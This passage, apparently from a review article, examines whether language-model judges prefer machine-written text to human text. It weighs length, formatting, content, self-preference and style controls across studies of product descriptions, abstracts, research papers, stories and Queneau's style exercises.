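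Laurito and colleagues controlled for content and length to different degrees in the three genres. For the products, GPT-4 reduced each human description to a list of facts and the models wrote from that list, so the human and machine descriptions should share most of their content. For the abstracts, the models read the rest of the paper. They wrote two to three times as much as the human authors until a word limit made the lengths roughly equal. For the films, the models received only the title and year, so their summaries may describe different events from the human ones. Laurito and colleagues describe no length limit for products or films.

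People judged only the texts by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The table shows how often people and judges chose the machine version.

| Genre | Machine writer | People | Judges | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| Abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| Abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

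The abstracts are the best controlled of the three. Both versions describe the same paper at about the same length, and abstracts rarely contain markdown, so length and formatting probably explain little of the 11-to-17-point gap. Confidence and hedging could still contribute, since Laurito and colleagues did not measure them.

The gap for products is much larger. Length may explain some of it, but the length preferences in other experiments look too small to explain most of it. In *PRIMEAPE*, Llama-3.3-70B chose the longer answer about ten points more often than people did, one of the largest excesses in that study. If GPT-4's product descriptions were always longer and the judges had the same excess, more than 40 of the 53 points would remain. This comparison is rough because the product descriptions may differ more in length than the *PRIMEAPE* answers did.

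A 2024 version of the paper includes a partial test of tone. Laurito and colleagues noticed that the machine descriptions tended to oversell the products, so they tried a second prompt that no longer asked for a description attractive to buyers. Averaged over eight judges, the preference for GPT-4's descriptions stayed at 83%, while the preference for GPT-3.5's fell from 66.5% to 61%. Sales language doesn't seem to be the main reason judges liked GPT-4's descriptions. The evidence is limited because the second prompt also left out the product's title, and the paper includes no measure of how much the tone changed.

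### Is the machine text simply better?

If GPT-4 writes better abstracts than researchers do, a judge should often choose GPT-4's. Laurito and colleagues therefore count as bias only the amount by which judges' preference for machine text exceeds people's. The judges chose GPT-4's abstracts 78% of the time, and much of that preference may be justified by this standard, since people leaned the same way. Their 89% preference for GPT-4's product descriptions is harder to justify, because people usually preferred the human-written ones.

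Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, defend this reasoning against a published letter. They describe the dispute as being about whether language models might simply communicate more effectively, and whether "identity" is the right way to describe what the judges respond to. They answer that the human texts were not a weak comparison, because sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and researchers work hard on their abstracts.

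Kulveit and colleagues accept that the result could also be described as a kind of halo effect, in which judges may respond to stylistic regularities typical of machine text and let the style improve their opinion of the product. They still consider this a mistake. A kettle is the same whichever description the judge reads, so the prose is poor evidence of its quality. This account is close to the surface-feature explanation, but it doesn't identify which regularities matter, and Kulveit and colleagues agree that researchers still need to separate the possible causes.

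They also agree that the study needs more human readers. It had 13, all research assistants, with six for each genre. With so few readers, one person's unusual taste can noticeably change the baseline.

The study's treatment of undecided readers may also exaggerate the gap. People could say that they had no preference, whereas judges were instructed to choose. In the 2024 version, people chose GPT-4's abstract 167 times and the human one 88 times, and expressed no preference 24 times. Laurito and colleagues divided 167 by all 279 responses to get 60%, which counts undecided readers as if they had chosen the human abstract. Excluding the undecided responses gives 65%. If the published 61% was calculated the same way, excluding them would shrink the gap for GPT-4's abstracts from 17 points to about 12. For products, the same correction raises people's rate in the 2024 version only from 28%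 to 30%.

### A preference that models share

Since the judges and the writers were the same five models, self-preference might explain the results. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this using the study's public data, which contain 21,828 valid choices. For each genre, he fitted this model:

y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ[i = j] + e_ij

Here y_ij is the share of choices in which judge j picked writer i's text over the human text. The term μ is the overall average, a_i is the appeal of writer i's text across all judges, b_j is judge j's overall preference for machine text, and e_ij is the residual. The bracket equals 1 when the judge and the writer are the same model and 0 otherwise, so γ is the extra preference a judge has for its own text. With five writers and five judges, γ is the average of the five own-text results minus the average of the other 20.

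Across the three genres, the preference for machine text that remained after controls (γ) was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. It was slightly negative for abstracts and largest for films, at 5.4 points. The test had a 97% chance of detecting an overall preference of 5 points, so one that large is unlikely, but a preference of 2 or 3 points is still possible.

The judges' shared preference was much larger. Every judge chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, and GPT-3.5's between 55% and 76%. Żatuchin discloses that the answer matters to the company he runs, which measures how AI systems describe brands. If models share a preference, one style of text can appeal to all of them. However, the data are public, so others can check the calculation.

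The result makes self-preference a poor explanation for these judges' choices. Explanations that apply to many models fit better, such as surface features common to machine text or text that is predictable to many models. Machine authorship alone can't explain the choices either, because the same judges favored GPT-4's descriptions much more than GPT-3.5's, so GPT-4's must contain more of whatever the judges favor.

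Position bias probably hides part of the preference. In the runs that recorded position, order alone decided a median of 40% of the pairs. Leaving those pairs out moved the machine text's share by 14.5 points on average. The judges' percentages can also vary between runs. In three runs of the same film comparison, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time.

Self-preference may be stronger in other tasks. Żatuchin applied the same test to an earlier question-answering study, in which a model read two passages, one of them machine-written. The preference for a model's own passage was 14.8 points, but that passage also repeats the answer the model would already give, so the preference may be for the content. He also cites a 2025 hiring study by Xu, Li and Jiang as evidence that self-preference varies between models.

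### Shorter papers with higher scores

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-REVal* a preference for machine text even though length should have worked against it. They took 100 human papers submitted to the ICLR conference and had DeepSeek models write 100 papers from the same keywords. DeepSeek-R1 then simulated the review process, playing three reviewers, the authors replying to them and the area chair weighing the reviews.

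The machine papers averaged 6.21 out of 10 and the human papers 5.94. When Li and colleagues compared papers with the same keywords, the machine paper scored higher in 66% of pairs and the human paper in 26%. With an acceptance threshold of 6, the simulated conference would have accepted 78% of the machine papers and 49% of the human ones.

A bias toward longer text is unlikely to explain the preference, since the machine papers were about 17% shorter and, among all 200 papers, longer ones tended to score slightly lower. Formatting is also an unlikely explanation, because the machine papers used the official ICLR template and prompts for the results section asked for paragraphs rather than lists.

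Li and colleagues also tried other reviewers on three of the ten topics. A version of GPT-4o gave the machine papers an average of 6.17 and the human papers 5.99, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave them 6.21 and 5.86. Since neither reviewer came from DeepSeek, self-preference can't be the only reason for the machine papers' higher scores.

However, the machine papers presented different research from the human papers whose keywords they shared. The DeepSeek models also predicted experimental results without running the experiments, and invented results can be as clear and impressive as the writer wants. A reviewer that reads only the paper may reward such results as good content, in which case the wording would have little to do with the higher score.

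The human baseline is also narrow. Li and colleagues chose the 15 pairs in which the machine paper had the largest lead in the judge's scores and asked 13 people with graduate-level training in computer science to compare them. Two people read each pair without being told who wrote the papers. They chose the human paper 56.7% of the time and the machine paper 33.3%, and the rest were ties. They preferred the human papers even though they saw them without their figures and appendices. But the judge's scores were most likely to be too generous to the machine paper in these pairs, so readers and the judge may disagree less on ordinary pairs.

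#### Polishing the human papers

A second experiment controls for content much better. A language model was told to rephrase the human papers paragraph by paragraph while preserving their content. When it had rephrased 40% of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94.

This rise of 0.25 points is not enough to show that wording explains almost all of the 0.28-point gap between the machine and human papers. The polished papers started from a lower average than the full set of human papers, and lower-scoring papers may have more room to improve. The polishing may also have made them clearer, which a reviewer should reward. Li and colleagues did not ask people to rate the polished versions, so the experiment shows that rewording affects scores but not how much of the effect is bias.

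Polishing also changed several features at once. It made the papers shorter and their wording more varied, which brought them closer to the machine papers. Distinct words made up 43% of the words in an average machine paper and 26% in an average human one. Shorter texts repeat fewer words, but a 17% difference in length is probably too small to explain that gap.

Li and colleagues suspect that judges also respond to how authors discuss problems. Human papers scored lower when their abstracts contained more words such as "bias", "risk" and "failure". Machine papers scored higher when their abstracts contained more of these words, and those abstracts stayed positive in tone. Judges might therefore dislike negative framing more than the topic itself. The word list also includes "unclear" and "limitation", which authors may use to qualify their own claims, so some of the pattern could overlap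 with hedging. The evidence is correlational, and the papers differed in many other ways.

### Short stories and essays

In the story study by Tutone and colleagues, the judge was Llama 3.3 70B and the machine writers were five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judge's ratings of machine and human stories differed significantly on 11 dimensions of creativity and people's ratings on two, but these counts make the contrast look simpler than it is. For seven of the dimensions, the table shows the machine stories' average rating minus the human stories' average, with ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

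| Dimension | People's gap | Judge's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Flexibility | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Fluency | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Authenticity | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Surprise | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| Elaboration | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Overall creativity | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The judge's gap between machine and human stories was larger than people's on nine of the 11 dimensions, but not on elaboration or overall creativity. The scale limits both of these results. For overall creativity, the judge gave every machine story the maximum score and human stories an average of 4.90, so the gap could not exceed 0.10.

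These stories are not controlled pairs. The human stories came from a Reddit writing forum, and the machine stories answered different prompts from the same forum. Tutone and colleagues told the models to write 200 to 500 words but did not limit the human stories to that range. They also asked the models for markdown, apparently to preserve paragraph breaks, so the layout may have differed slightly. Length is a particular concern because Llama 3.3 70B favoured longer text in two other studies.

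Translation may also have affected the human baseline. Every story was available in English and Italian, and 105 of the 115 readers were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian, while the models that wrote the machine stories translated their own. Anyone reading in Italian therefore saw machine wording in both sets, which could have hidden differences in style that were visible to a judge reading the English originals.

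Language-model judges and people can still differ widely on better-matched stories. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares 60 pairs of stories of 400 to 600 words, with both stories in a pair written from the same premise. One came from a model trained to reason at length before answering and the other from a more conventional model. The paper reports that seven readers chose the reasoning model's story 55.2% of the time, while a set of language-model judges gave it the higher average score in 59 of the 60 pairs.

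In the 20 pairs of stories from two DeepSeek models, readers chose the reasoning model's story 42.9% of the time, but the judges scored it higher in 19 pairs. The judges included Qwen3.5-397B, a model from 2026. These results show that judges can share a strong preference that readers lack, even when the texts have similar lengths. They don't measure a preference for machine text over human text, because both stories in each pair were machine text.

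Sentence length may explain some of the remaining preference. Stories with shorter sentences scored higher for engagement (a correlation of −0.70), and the reasoning models wrote shorter sentences. The machine papers in *LLM-REVal* also had shorter sentences, though the correlation with scores was only −0.14. Vocabulary is a less consistent predictor, because more varied wording went with higher scores for the research papers but lower scores on most dimensions for the stories. Familiarity doesn't easily explain the story results either, since the reasoning models' stories were less predictable to Llama 3.1 70B.

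Correct spelling is another possible influence. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) analysed the scores that three students of Korean language and literature gave to six student essays and 24 machine essays. The machine essays averaged 71.8 out of 100 and the student essays 53.4. Spelling and suitably formal language accounted for 44.7% of the difference.

Park and Han didn't use a language-model judge, so their results can't show how much of the preference remains after controls. But they do show that people also reward polished writing, so an unbiased judge might not choose machine and human text equally often. The readers knew which sources the essays came from, though not who wrote each one, and had helped design the scoring rules after seeing the sources of earlier essays. Mistakes could also have affected the results of Tutone and colleagues' study, since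 stories from an internet forum may contain errors that machine stories lack.

### A comparison with no overall preference

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, found no preference for GPT-4's text when judges didn't know who had written it. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of the versions in Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite a plain version of the story in the same 30 styles. Both sets told the same basic story, but the prompt didn't limit length.

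Thirteen language models and 556 people chose which of two passages better matched a named style. Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's passage 49.4% of the time (95% interval, 46.5% to 52.3%), and people chose it 55.3% of the time. The models therefore chose machine text about six points less often than people did, the reverse of the gap for product descriptions.

The task may explain some of this. The judges chose the text that best matched a style such as Cockney dialect, where the fluent, standard prose typical of chatbots is no advantage. One exercise required a story without the letter "e", and GPT-4's version used the letter nine times. The human texts also came from a celebrated writer and a skilled translator, so they were stronger competition than forum posts.

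Judges can also have preferences in particular styles even when the average is near 50%. In the science-fiction exercise, judges chose GPT-4's passage in 30 of 38 verdicts, while people chose it in 15 of 30. Queneau's version uses invented alien words, while GPT-4's mostly moves the story to a space station. The judges may have preferred the more conventional approach, but one exercise with so few verdicts can't establish a general pattern.

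Haverals and Martin then had 14 models write passages and judge one another's work against Queneau's. When the passages were unlabeled, judges chose the machine's 54.5% of the time (interval 53.2% to 55.8%). This preference is small, but people did not judge the new passages, so it may be no larger than the preference people would show.

Labels had a much stronger effect. With correct labels, judges chose GPT-4's passage only 29.8% of the time. When the labels were swapped, so that GPT-4's passage was labelled as human, they chose it 64.1% of the time. People's choices moved in the same direction but by less, from 47.8% to 61.5%. The judges therefore penalised text labelled as machine-written. This makes it less likely that judges in other studies chose machine text because they identified it as machine-written, although a judge might respond differently to a style than to an explicit label.

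### Putting both texts into the same style

Rewriting both texts in one style can show how much of a preference depends on wording. *Beyond the Surface* applies this method to self-preference, using pairs of machine answers to everyday instructions. It measures self-preference as

judge's win rate for its own answers − reference judges' win rate for the same answers

The reference verdicts came from other language models. Subtracting them prevents a judge from looking biased merely because its answers are good. On a sample of 100 pairs, the three reference judges together agreed with human annotators 74% of the time, so the correction is useful but imperfect.

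DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote both answers in the same style, either attractive or humorous. The table gives the published examples in percentage points.

| Judge | Shared style | Self-preference before | Self-preference after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |

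Self-preference fell by 30% to 61% in these examples but did not disappear, so the original wording seems to account for a substantial part of it. The rest could come from content, or from traces of the original style that survived rewriting. The check on content was fairly weak because it compared numerical representations of the texts' overall meaning, which might not reveal a small factual change.

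These percentages don't apply to the preference for machine text over human text, because language models wrote both answers in every pair. Self-preference was also tiny in Żatuchin's analysis, but the general preference for machine text was large.

The same design could still help with human text. If researchers had one model rewrite both the human and the machine version of an abstract, and the judges' preference then vanished, the preference was probably caused by wording rather than content. The test would not show which features of the wording mattered, because rewriting changes tone, sentence length and vocabulary together. *LLM-REVal* comes closest to this design, but Li and colleagues polished only the human papers.

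### Why there is no single figure for what remains

The comparisons differ in what they hold equal. A positive number in the last column means that judges chose machine text more often than people did.

| Comparison | Length | Markdown | Content | Judges minus people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's product descriptions | No limit described | Normally none | Same list of facts | +53 points |
| GPT-4's abstracts | Roughly equal | Normally none | Same paper | +17 points |
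| GPT-4's film summaries | No limit described | Normally none | Same film, possibly different details | +12 points |
| Research papers | Machine text shorter | Same template | Same keywords, different research | People judged only 15 selected pairs |
| Polished research papers | Changed by polishing | Same template | Intended to be the same | No human baseline |
| Short stories | Not matched | Requested for machine text | Different prompts | Larger gap in scores on 9 of 11 dimensions |
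| GPT-4's literary exercises | No limit in prompt | No instruction in prompt | Same basic story | −6 points |

None of these studies controlled for confidence or hedging. The penalty for "I'm not sure" probably matters little for abstracts. But a researcher may write that results "suggest" something where a chatbot writes that they "demonstrate" it, and that difference could affect which text a judge prefers.

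A fuller test would measure all four features in the same pairs of human and machine text and collect verdicts from both language-model judges and people. A regression like the one in *Skewed Score* could then estimate how much of the gap the four features don't explain, though the usual problems with such controls would still apply.

If newer judges penalize extra words, as the 2026 judges in Lukassen and colleagues' padding test did, length may now reduce the preference for machine text that it once increased.

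Without such a test, a single percentage would be misleading. Even when GPT-4 wrote all the machine text, the gap between judges and people ranges from −6 to +53 points, so any average would depend mainly on which genres and tasks it included.
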